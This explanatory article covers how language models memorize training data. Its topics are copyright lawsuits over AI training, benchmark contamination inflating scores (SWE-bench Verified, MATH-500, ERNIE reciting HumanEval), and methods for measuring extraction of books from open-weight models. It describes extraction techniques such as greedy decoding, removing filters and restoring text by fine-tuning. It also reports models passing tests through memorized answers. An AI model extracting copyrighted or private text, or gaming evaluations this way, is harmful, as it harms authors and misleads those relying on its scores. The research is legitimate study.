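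In 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the AI developer Ross Intelligence in a case that differs from those about chatbots. Ross had trained a legal search tool on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Westlaw, a competing service. A Delaware judge had decided in 2025 that this was not fair use, mainly because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the appeals judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but that copyright lawyers expect others to test the ruling's reasoning in such cases soon. The Third Circuit's decisions don't bind the federal courts in New York or California, where the largest cases against chatbot developers are.

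One of those is the Times's case, which a New York court now handles together with suits by other news publishers. In 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the claim that the models' outputs were too similar to the publishers' articles. The publishers then asked for a ruling without trial, but only on training. OpenAI filed its opposition on 23 October 2026. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI argues that pretraining was transformative, meaning that it used the articles for a new purpose, and that the publishers confuse pretraining with ChatGPT's separate web browsing. OpenAI says that it filtered the publishers' websites out of its data with a blocklist and did not bypass paywalls. It also argues that ChatGPT very rarely repeats articles verbatim in ordinary conversations. If so, few readers are getting articles from ChatGPT instead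 of the Times, which would help OpenAI on the question of market harm.

### What each theory requires of training

Suppose a model has memorized a chapter of a current novel without permission. The table shows what would count as a copy under each theory, before a court considers fair use or any exception.

| Situation | Any substantial memorization is a copy | Only easily extracted text is a copy | Only outputs count |
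|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks for the chapter and gets it | The weights and the answer | The weights and the answer | The answer |
| A filter blocks the answer | The weights | Unclear, since a court could test the weights or the filtered service | Nothing |
| The developer publishes the weights without a filter | Every download | Every download | Each answer that contains the chapter |
| The chapter comes out only after millions of tries | Probably the weights | Probably nothing but the rare answer itself | The rare answer |

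If any substantial memorization is a copy, as Cooper and Grimmelmann argue, the developer has to act before or during training. She can get permission to use a novel, leave it out, or train in a way that keeps the model from memorizing long passages of it. Leaving out the publisher's copy isn't enough, because fans may have posted chapters on a hundred websites. She also can't tell from the text alone whether a work is protected.

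A test of easy extraction is less strict, because the developer could let the model keep traces of the chapter as long as extracting it takes serious effort. If training lowers the probability of every token in a 50-token passage from 99% to 70%, the chance that random sampling produces the whole passage falls from about 60% to about one in 55 million. But the right token is still the most probable at every step, so greedy decoding will produce the whole passage on the first try. A company can control the decoding method in its own chatbot, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose greedy decoding. To make extraction hard for them as well, training has to make a wrong token more probable than the right one at some points in the passage.

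If only a model's outputs can infringe copyright, the developer of a closed chatbot may not need to prevent memorization. The developer could instead train the model to refuse requests for a copyrighted chapter and add a filter to its outputs. The filter would need to catch more than exact matches, because an answer with a few changed words can still copy the author's expression. It should also let through short quotations, such as two sentences for a book review, which copyright law in many countries allows.

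This option is much less useful for open-weight models, because users can remove the filter and fine-tuning can restore text that seemed to be gone from the model. So a developer who wants to publish weights without distributing the chapter has good reason to prevent memorization during training, even where the law covers only outputs.

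## The case for keeping test questions out of memory

Developers, governments and customers compare models by their benchmark scores. A score is useful because it predicts how a model will handle questions it has never seen, but it no longer does if the model learned the answers in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares training on test questions to showing students the questions and solutions before an exam. The students may not memorize every answer, but they will do better than those who saw nothing.

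OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that test results also inform the company's decisions about safety and model releases. An inflated programming score could lead a company to restrict a model that is less capable than it looks. A memorized safety test is more dangerous, because a model could pass it and still behave badly in situations the test doesn't cover.

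This objection doesn't apply to every test. The German-law benchmark described earlier tests whether a model can reproduce the exact text of a provision, so a model that has memorized the provision has the ability the benchmark measures. Contamination matters when a test is supposed to measure something other than recall, such as reasoning or programming.

### How leaked questions raise a score

A simple formula gives the size of the effect:

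score = (1 − c) × a + c × m

Suppose a model answers 60% of new questions correctly, but a fifth of the test leaked into its training data, and it gets 95% of those questions right. Its score is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%, which is higher than that of a rival that scores 65% without having seen any of the questions.

The gain is c × (m − a), so weaker models gain more. A model that answers only 30% of new questions correctly would score 43% on the same test, a gain of 13 points instead of 7. (The formula assumes that the leaked questions are about as hard as the rest.)

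In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) produced this effect deliberately. They added 50 questions from each of five benchmarks to the training data and held out 950 from each. They then trained models that differed only in how strongly a training setting pushed them to memorize. Between the lowest and highest settings, accuracy on the leaked questions rose by about 10 percentage points in the smallest model and 21 in the largest. Accuracy on the held-out questions barely changed, so the models had memorized the leaked questions without getting better at the subject.

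### Models that remember the test

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each task comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. AI developers routinely quoted their scores when they released new models, but OpenAI stopped reporting its own in February 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

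OpenAI used GPT-5 to question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. One model judged how much these three remembered, another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and people reviewed the strongest cases. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original programmers' repair or exact details of the task description. Claude quoted a code comment word for word. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks this affected, so the audit doesn't show how much memorization raised the scores.

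Memory was especially valuable on this benchmark because many of the hidden tests were faulty. Engineers examined 138 tasks that an older model, o3, did not consistently solve, and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned. One required a parameter named "edit_only", and GPT-5.2 mentioned that name in its written reasoning, along with roughly which version of the software had introduced it. If a model without such knowledge failed all 82 faulty tasks, it could score at most about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so there was little room to improve without relying on memory.

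Contamination can also mislead researchers about how to train models. In 2025, researchers reported that reinforcement learning made Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models better at math even when the rewards were random. The same training did little for Meta's Llama. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen had already memorized MATH-500, the set of 500 competition problems used as the test.

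In a prefix test, researchers gave each model only the first 60% of every problem in an older set of math problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced the rest for 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. Neither model completed any problem from a newer set published in May 2025. Qwen's failure on the newer set makes it very unlikely that it was simply good at guessing how math problems end.

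Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data. Qwen improved steadily when trained on these problems with correct rewards, but training with random rewards was unstable and brought no reliable gain. They attribute the earlier results to a bias in the training method, which tends to reinforce tokens that are already very probable, including those of a memorized answer. The evidence that Qwen had memorized MATH-500 is strong, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker, because long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways and the researchers also gave partial credit for near misses on the arithmetic.

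Some newer models recite test questions without being asked. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) examined four open-weight base models on 20 benchmarks. A base model often writes another question after answering one, and the researchers checked whether these extra questions came from the same benchmark. They counted a match only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the correct answer.

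Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typing error in one of them. It also reproduced 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of GSM8K.

The researchers then recalculated each model's average score with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place among the four to last, while DeepSeek lost only 1.5 points. This deliberately harsh method cuts ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to under 4%, though a capable model would surely solve many of those problems without having seen them. ERNIE's real ability probably lies between the two averages, so it may deserve to rank above last, though it hasn't earned first place.

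### Reworded and translated questions

A model can also learn to solve a test question from training examples that are worded differently. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such examples in the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They searched all the data from the later training stages and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. Software picked out the texts most similar to the test questions, and a language model judged whether they posed the same problem.

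They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they took from the contest site CodeForces. They also tried the filters that AI companies have described in their reports, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues used MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles that includes murder mysteries. They rewrote half of its 250 questions and mixed four versions of each into 10,000 fine-tuning examples, matching their estimate of how often duplicates of an MBPP exercise occur naturally. The three models trained on this mix scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the questions than models trained on clean examples. Olmo's score on a different set of detective puzzles stayed flat, which suggests that it had learned only MuSR's kind of question. But Olmo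 did little better than chance on those puzzles to begin with, so the comparison is weak.

Translation hides contamination even better. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four small models on Arabic translations of questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, then tested them on the English originals. All four improved, with Mistral 7B rising from 57.7% to 69.0% and Qwen3 1.7B from 55.3% to 58.1%. One detection method, which looks for unusually confident predictions of the English text, did no better than chance. Some of the improvement may come from extra practice, because the comparison models were not trained on other questions in place of the Arabic ones.

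This is a particular problem for languages with few tests. According to *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), 36% of the languages it surveyed appear in only one dataset. If that dataset is a translation of a leaked English test, there may be no reliable evidence of how well a model handles the language.

### Keeping questions out of the training data

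The usual precaution is to search the training data for passages that overlap with the test. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that 175 of the 450 questions in its logic test shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with the training data. Removing those questions changed individual models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points. The researchers nearly missed the problem because they assumed the source of those questions was used only for testing and left it out of their original check.

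Overlap search requires access to the training data, which most companies keep private, and it misses changes in wording. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), a search tool that tolerates such changes, flagged 36 examples that an exact search had not. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that even after a developer deletes every exact copy, the data may still contain fragments of solutions, online discussions of the questions, and artificial training examples based on them. A developer could use a looser search, but would then also delete ordinary textbook exercises.

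A canary string is a unique run of random characters that a benchmark's creators put in their files so that developers can find and remove those files before training. (The canaries in the privacy experiments were secrets planted to measure leakage.) The string works only if developers look for it and people who copy the questions copy it too. Someone who discusses three questions in a blog post will probably leave it out. OpenAI recommends filtering strictly for canary strings, but the strings could not have fully protected SWE-bench Verified, because its bug reports and repairs were public before anyone turned them into a test.

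Evaluators can also keep a test private. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, publishes a ranking and some sample questions but withholds the real ones. But outsiders can't repeat a private test or look for mistakes in it, and mistakes are common even in carefully made tests. When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorization. It later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. A private test also may not stay private, because testing a company's closed model usually means sending the questions to that company's servers.

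New questions avoid contamination as long as nobody publishes them or their answers. They are expensive because experts have to write and check them, and evaluators need to keep replacing them.

### Whether early exposure fades

A model may forget test questions if it trains on enough other text afterwards. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) added benchmark questions to the training data of a model with 124 million parameters, repeating some questions 144 times. The model initially did much better on these questions than on others. After another 12.5 billion tokens of clean text, about 100 for each parameter, the advantage had disappeared.

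The results were similar in a larger model, OLMo-7B. Training on four copies of each question raised its accuracy by 17 points on average, and completing 13% of its remaining training then removed 87% of that gain. On two of the four benchmarks, an advantage of about two points remained.

Part of the reason is weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. If the settings stay constant, the direct trace of an old adjustment fades like this:

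share remaining = (1 − learning rate × weight decay)^(number of later steps)

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, about 5% of a training update remains after 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues found that models forgot even faster in their experiments. They estimate that the largest Llama 3 model had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data by the end of training. They caution that random strings and unique personal details may behave differently, so the result doesn't show that a model will forget a leaked address.

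Forgetting may also be incomplete. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found substantial forgetting, but the model kept a measurable advantage on questions that had appeared 144 times. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that a model forgets less of its fine-tuning material if that material was already familiar from pretraining.

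Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, found that the advantage a model gains from training on test questions can seem to disappear and then return. They put five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test questions into the first 2 billion of 25 billion training tokens. By the end of this training, the contaminated models did about as well as clean ones. After both groups were trained further on clean practice problems, the contaminated models scored higher again, in most cases by 2 to 4 points. These models had at most 4 billion parameters, so the effect could differ in the largest models.

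Training order is a poor safeguard. Developers can't arrange for a model to see test questions early in training unless they know where the questions are, and if they know that, they can delete them. Real leaks are also likely to be scattered through the data, and Bordt and colleagues found that models remembered questions best when the repetitions were spread across training.

### The comparison with past exam papers

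A developer might argue that a model can learn a real skill from test questions, just as students legitimately prepare for exams by working through old papers. Some experiments support this. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten MBPP exercises, its score on HumanEval, a different programming test, rose from 55% to 67%. Training on exact copies brought no such gain.

The effect of leaked test questions also depends on the later stages of training. Kocyigit and Yildirim found that after ordinary fine-tuning, the contaminated models had an advantage only on the tests that had leaked. After reinforcement learning, they also had an advantage, though a smaller one, on similar tests that hadn't leaked, so they had apparently learned something general from the leaked questions.

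Past exam papers are fair preparation because the real exam has new questions. By the same reasoning, a developer can train on an old benchmark as long as she doesn't present the model's score on it as a measure of ability. Spiesberger and colleagues consider the bolder proposal that developers train models on every common task and stop worrying about unfamiliar ones. They accept that this might produce useful models, but want developers to be open about it. This approach would be a bad basis for safety tests, which are meant to predict how a model will behave in situations its developer did not foresee.

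Evaluators can distinguish memory from skill by changing the test. The table shows on which versions of the test a model should keep its advantage, depending on what it has learned.

| Test | Memorized answers | Learned this test's kind of question | Learned a general skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same questions, reworded | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Same questions, with changed numbers or requirements | No | Yes | Yes |
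| New questions of the same kind and difficulty | No | Yes | Yes |
| A different test of the same ability | No | No | Yes |

Rewording is the easiest way to change a test question, and *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* describes a check that uses nine paraphrases of each question. But a model that learned a question in Arabic can answer it in English, so it may well be able to answer a paraphrase too.

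Changing the requirements is a stricter test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that the success rate of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an agent from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from 83.8% to 68.0% when the agent attempted altered versions of 89 programming tasks. The altered tasks may have been harder, but difficulty can't explain an earlier finding about Kimi K3.1. When researchers changed a task so that it contradicted a rule in the old hidden tests, the model kept following the old rule.

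The best-known set of new questions is GSM1k, which researchers wrote in 2024 to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K. Some model families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did nearly as well as on GSM8K. This kind of comparison depends on the two sets being equally hard, which evaluators can check by giving both to people, or to models trained before either set existed.

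### How this differs from privacy and copyright

Memorizing test questions harms the people who rely on a model's score. The content of the questions is harmless, and most of them are public. One of the HumanEval problems that ERNIE recited is to work out how many mangoes are in a basket of fruit. A chatbot can give a user the answer without hurting anyone, and test writers usually want people to read and share their questions.

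The remedies differ too. An output filter that blocks long copied passages can keep a novel's text from readers, but it won't stop a model from giving a memorized test answer that is a single number. Training the model to forget the exact wording isn't enough either, since the answer is just as useful in other words or another language. But test questions need to stay out of memory only while the test is in use. The woman hiding from her former partner would have to move again if her address leaked, whereas evaluators can retire a leaked benchmark and write another.

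Keeping every useful clue out of training would also make models worse at their work. GPT-5.2 seems to have learned about "edit_only" from the software's public release notes. That spoiled the test, but a programmer who uses the software would want the model to have that information.

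## How much models memorize and how often it surfaces

OpenAI calls regurgitation a rare bug, while some writers suing AI companies describe language models as giant copying machines. Both sides can cite real measurements because they measure different things: how much of the training text is in the weights, how much of it someone could extract in a reasonable number of tries, or how often it appears in answers to people who didn't ask for it. A model can score high on the first measure and very low on the last.

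### Telling memorization from good guessing

A model that continues a passage word for word may have memorized it, or may just be good at predicting text. In an extreme case, a user types a paragraph and asks the model to repeat it. Cooper and colleagues tried this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. The model repeated passages equally often whether or not they were in its training data, so repeating a passage on request is no evidence of memorization.

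Published methods can fail in the same way. One method searches for a prompt that makes the model produce a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. It counts a famous line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take," as memorized by Llama 2 13B. Cooper and colleagues found that it also counts a sentence of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson spoke during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training ended. The method therefore can't show that Llama 2 memorized Gretzky's line, though the model may well have.

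Their remedy is the matched comparison. The researcher collects passages of the same kind that the model cannot have trained on, such as Wikipedia entries written after its training ended. She scores them exactly as she scores the passages from the training data, usually by the probability that the model gives to the correct continuation. For each training passage she then calculates:

p-value = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of unseen passages)

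Suppose a researcher has 999 passages the model has never seen, and four of them score at least as high as the passage she is testing. Including the tested passage, five of the 1,000 score that high, so the p-value is 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.5%. If the model had never seen the tested passage either, that passage would be equally likely to land at any rank, so it would reach the top five only 0.5% of the time. She chooses a limit in advance, such as 1%, and claims memorization only if the p-value is no higher.

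The limit applies to each passage separately. Someone who tests 10,000 passages at 1% should expect up to 100 false alarms even if the model has memorized none of them. With only 50 unseen passages, the p-value can't fall below 1 in 51, or about 2%. A passage that fails the test may still be in the weights in a form that this prompt didn't elicit.

Cooper and colleagues applied the method to OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2021 to 2023, which were in its training data, and 5,000 from 2024, which were not. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and used greedy decoding. The model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the unseen ones. Good guessing would therefore produce about 24% of the apparent extractions (1.84 ÷ 7.54). Several well-known studies have counted matches this short without comparing them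 with results on unseen text.

When the model had to produce 50 tokens, it completed 0.74% of the training passages and almost none of the unseen ones. The one apparent false positive was text that had actually been in the training data.

Longer passages give fewer matches, but those matches are better evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues also scored the passages by their exact probability instead of by whether greedy decoding reproduced them. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, they could show memorization for 2.64% of the 50-token passages but only 1.06% of the 10-token ones. Short continuations are often predictable without memorization, so even a very high probability may be weak evidence of it.

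Other researchers argue that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization, because models sometimes complete text word for word even when it was not in their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that these researchers overlooked near-copies of the supposedly unseen text in the training data, and that the false-alarm rate can be measured and kept low. Their reply is convincing when there is similar text, which the model did not train on, to use as a comparison. It is weaker for the Sherlock Holmes stories, because there are no new ones by Arthur Conan Doyle to compare them with. A researcher would have to use other detective fiction and accept a less certain result.

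### Memorized text that never appears

Because of the randomness in most chatbots' output, a memorized passage may come out on one try and not on the next. If a single try succeeds with probability q, the chance that all n tries fail is (1 − q)ⁿ, and so:

chance of at least one success in n tries = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, use the same relationship to find how many tries are necessary:

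n = log(1 − desired chance) ÷ log(1 − q)

If a model has a 1% chance of producing a passage on each try, it takes 459 tries to have a 99% chance of seeing the passage at least once. The table shows how quickly the number of tries grows.

| Probability on one try | Tries for a 99% chance | Time at 1,000 tries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 35% (the *Great Gatsby* quotation) | 11 | 0.01 seconds |
| 1% | 459 | Half a second |
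| 0.1% | 4,603 | 5 seconds |
| One in a million | 4.6 million | 77 minutes |
| 10⁻²¹ | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 146 billion years |

A popular chatbot has so many users that an unlikely continuation can appear several times even if no user enters the same prompt twice. If a million people each enter the same opening once, a continuation with a probability of one in 100,000 will appear about ten times.

The last row of the table comes from a real case. Cooper and colleagues took four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B and paired each with a book the same author published after the model's training. For Suzanne Collins's *The Hunger Games*, they used her 2025 novel *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They removed quotations from older works, such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and found the highest probability the model assigned to any remaining 50-token passage of the new book. For the four pairs, this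 maximum ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. They counted a passage of the older book as memorized if its probability exceeded the maximum for its pair.

These limits look very small because they apply to whole passages rather than single tokens. A 50-token passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ has a geometric mean of about 38% per token, and no 50-token passage the author wrote later was that predictable.

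By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but almost nothing of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. The results are fairly robust, since raising the limit for *The Da Vinci Code* by a factor of 100,000 only lowers its figure to 55.6%.

Yet only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would appear word for word, with 95% reliability, within 100,000 tries. Allowing differences of up to five tokens raises this to 18.7%. More than half of the novel is therefore measurably in the weights but very unlikely to come out by chance. Cooper and colleagues want researchers to reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that the matched comparison shows the model memorized and that a realistic number of tries would produce.

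The number of tries needed to extract a passage depends on the decoding method. Some methods that search for probable text can find certain low-probability passages with about as much computation as 20 ordinary tries. Greedy decoding makes only one attempt, and Lemley and Cooper point out that studies relying on it miss a large amount of text that other methods can extract.

### Most books hardly at all, a few nearly whole

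In the latest version of their study, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They picked 100 of the books at random. The other 100 included works by authors who sued Meta, along with popular and obscure titles, so famous books make up a larger share of the sample than of Books3 as a whole.

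The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time. At every position, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. *The Great Gatsby* required about 27,000 of these calculations. They counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is cautious. They also tested a novel published after the models' training, and its most probable passage had a chance of about one in 10 quadrillion, excluding the copyright notice and popular quotations.

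Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. The large Llama models were the main exception, though how much they had memorized varied widely from book to book. The table shows how much of two books falls within passages that a model would produce with a probability of at least 1% or 50%. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at least 1% | At least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | At least 50% |
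|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B had also memorized essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. It had memorized about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, had memorized about 4% and 6%. Model size alone can't explain such differences, so something in the data or training must contribute to them. Among Meta's models, newer ones generally memorized more of a given book than older ones of similar size.

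The figures also depend on how much context the tester supplies. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens. But parts of *We Were Eight Years in Power* could not be extracted, no matter how long the prompt was.

This method recovers a book in fragments, and its user must already have the book to supply the context. So Cooper and colleagues also tried to regenerate *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the first few words of its first chapter. Llama 3.1 70B produced nearly the whole 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1, and most of the differences were in formatting. The researchers describe this as an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the other books they tested.

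### Why an average says little about a given work

Cooper and colleagues drew random passages from all of Books3 and found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of them. That figure describes the whole collection, so even if a defendant quoted it accurately in court, George Orwell's estate couldn't use it to determine how much of *1984* the model had memorized. Kadrey would also be wrong to infer from it that the model must hold a noticeable part of his novel.

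Developers usually publish averages of this kind. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test that gives the model 50 tokens from a training passage and checks whether it reproduces the next 50, using passages drawn evenly from different parts of the training data. The report shows the rates only in a chart, and concludes that Gemma 3 memorizes long text at a much lower rate than earlier Google models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about a family of larger Google models. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), which repeated the test with about a million passages, memorization has fallen with each generation of Gemma because of changes in how Google builds and trains the models. Memorization has therefore fallen in Google's models and risen in Meta's, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

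Counting only exact copies now misses a larger share of what models memorize, and so overstates how much memorization has declined. The Gemma 3 team also counted near-copies, in which up to 10% of the text may differ, and found roughly 24 times as much approximate as exact memorization. That ratio was 1.5 for the first Gemma and 14 for Gemini 1.5.

The team found no personal information in the memorized passages. This is encouraging, but there could still be many rare cases. If a random sample of n items contains no examples of something, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n (with 95% confidence). For a sample of a million passages, that is three in a million. Google trained the largest Gemma 3 model on 14 trillion tokens, which would make 280 billion passages of 50 tokens. Three in a million of those is 840,000 passages.

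A model's storage capacity also limits the average. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that language models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Their models, trained on invented biographies, reached that figure when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and stored about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times. In 2025, John Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings, which a model can only memorize, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

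At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters, such as the largest Gemma 3, can store about 97 billion bits. Suppose ordinary prose takes only 3 bits per token to store exactly, because the model can already predict much of it. Then the model can memorize at most about 32 billion tokens, or 0.2% of its training data.

But a single novel of 100,000 tokens would take up only 300,000 bits on the same assumption, or about three millionths of the model's capacity. The model has plenty of room for any particular book, so the capacity estimates give an author no reason to think it hasn't memorized hers. Someone would have to test the model on that book to find out.

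### What comes out when nobody is trying

All these tests prompt the model with a passage from its training data, which few users do. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared such prompts with less targeted ones, using a framework called PROPME. They used three base models whose training data they could search completely: the 7-billion-parameter Comma, a version of Comma trained further on mostly Danish text, and OLMo 3 32B. They checked the Danish version against both its English and its Danish data, for a total of four model-data pairs.

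They generated 10,000 texts for each pair in each setting and searched them for stretches of at least 50 tokens that also appeared in the training data. Before using the everyday sentences and the sentences from similar sources as prompts, they removed any that occurred in the training data. The table gives the range across the four pairs.

| What the model received | Texts containing a copied stretch of 50 tokens or more |
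|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence from a source similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing at all | 1.9–41.4% |

The models copied far less when prompted with natural sentences than in the prefix test. But with an empty prompt, they copied about as much as in the prefix test, or more, in three of the four pairs. In the fourth pair, the Danish version of Comma copied little from its English data because it wrote mostly in Danish.

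Barmina and colleagues express the comparison as a propensity score:

propensity = rate without targeting ÷ (rate without targeting + rate in the prefix test)

A score of 0.5 means the two rates are equal. OLMo 3 copied long stretches in 41.4% of its texts with an empty prompt and in about 9% in the prefix test, so its score was 41.4 ÷ (41.4 + 9), or 0.82. For natural sentences, the four pairs scored between 0.04 and 0.22. Because the score is a ratio, a model that hardly ever copies anything can still have a high one.

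Most of the text that models produced from empty prompts was harmless. It was mainly licences, code and templates, and in Danish, formulaic notices from 18th- and 19th-century newspapers. Of the 100 OLMo 3 texts that Barmina and colleagues inspected, 72 were code or coding exercises. But repetition in the training data doesn't fully explain the copying. When they counted only stretches that occurred once in that data, Comma still copied slightly more with an empty prompt (6.6% of texts) than in the prefix test (5.1%).

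The usual prefix test checks only whether the model continues the document it was given, which the models in this study did in 1.0 to 2.2% of cases. Most of the long copied stretches came from other documents, so the test would have missed them.

These results don't transfer directly to chatbots. The study tested base models, and further training as an assistant may make copying more or less common. Chatbot users also always enter a prompt, and they often ask for a work by its title, which the study did not test.

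A chatbot's prompt also usually contains other material, such as the developer's instructions or retrieved documents. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) put unrelated or loosely related documents in front of 50,000 passages from a web collection and repeated the prefix test on three models trained to follow instructions. The extra text prevented extraction more often than it enabled it. Nearly all the changes affected passages close to the threshold, and strongly memorized passages could be extracted regardless of what preceded them. A few passages became extractable only with the extra text, so a test without it would have missed them.

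*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) measures how much web text chatbots reproduce when given everyday tasks, such as writing a letter or a tutorial. Aerni and colleagues searched a snapshot of the web for stretches of at least 50 characters from the chatbots' answers. Up to 15% of a model's text consisted of stretches found there, a much larger share than in human writing on the same tasks.

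The study is better evidence that chatbots use stock phrases than that they leak training documents. A 50-character match is only about 10 tokens long, and at that length a quarter of OLMo 2's apparent extractions were no better than guessing. Many of the matches are stock phrases, such as a film review's praise for "stunning" cinematography. Companies also don't publish their training data, so a match on the web doesn't prove that the model trained on that page.

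### Twenty-four copies in 20 million conversations

The largest count from real use comes from the lawsuit by The New York Times and other news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to PayAuthors, OpenAI told the court in October 2026 that its expert had found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or about one per 830,000 conversations. OpenAI added that the publishers' experts had found similarly tiny rates.

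In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the publishers and their expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations, or 200 to 1,200, would contain relevant output. These figures are higher than the 24 but don't contradict it, because an output can be relevant to the case without copying an article word for word.

The publishers' main arguments don't depend on how often OpenAI's models regurgitate articles. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers argue that OpenAI copied whole articles to train its models and to support ChatGPT's answers, that it did so for the same purpose as theirs, delivering news to readers, and that it bears the burden of proving this does not harm their market. If the court agrees, OpenAI will need more than a low rate of regurgitation to win.

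The publishers have also attacked the evidence. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they asked the judge to penalize OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for their content. But logs could be incomplete even if OpenAI did nothing wrong. A proposed order in the Southern District of New York (2025) records the court's hypothetical example of people who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall and then delete the conversation.

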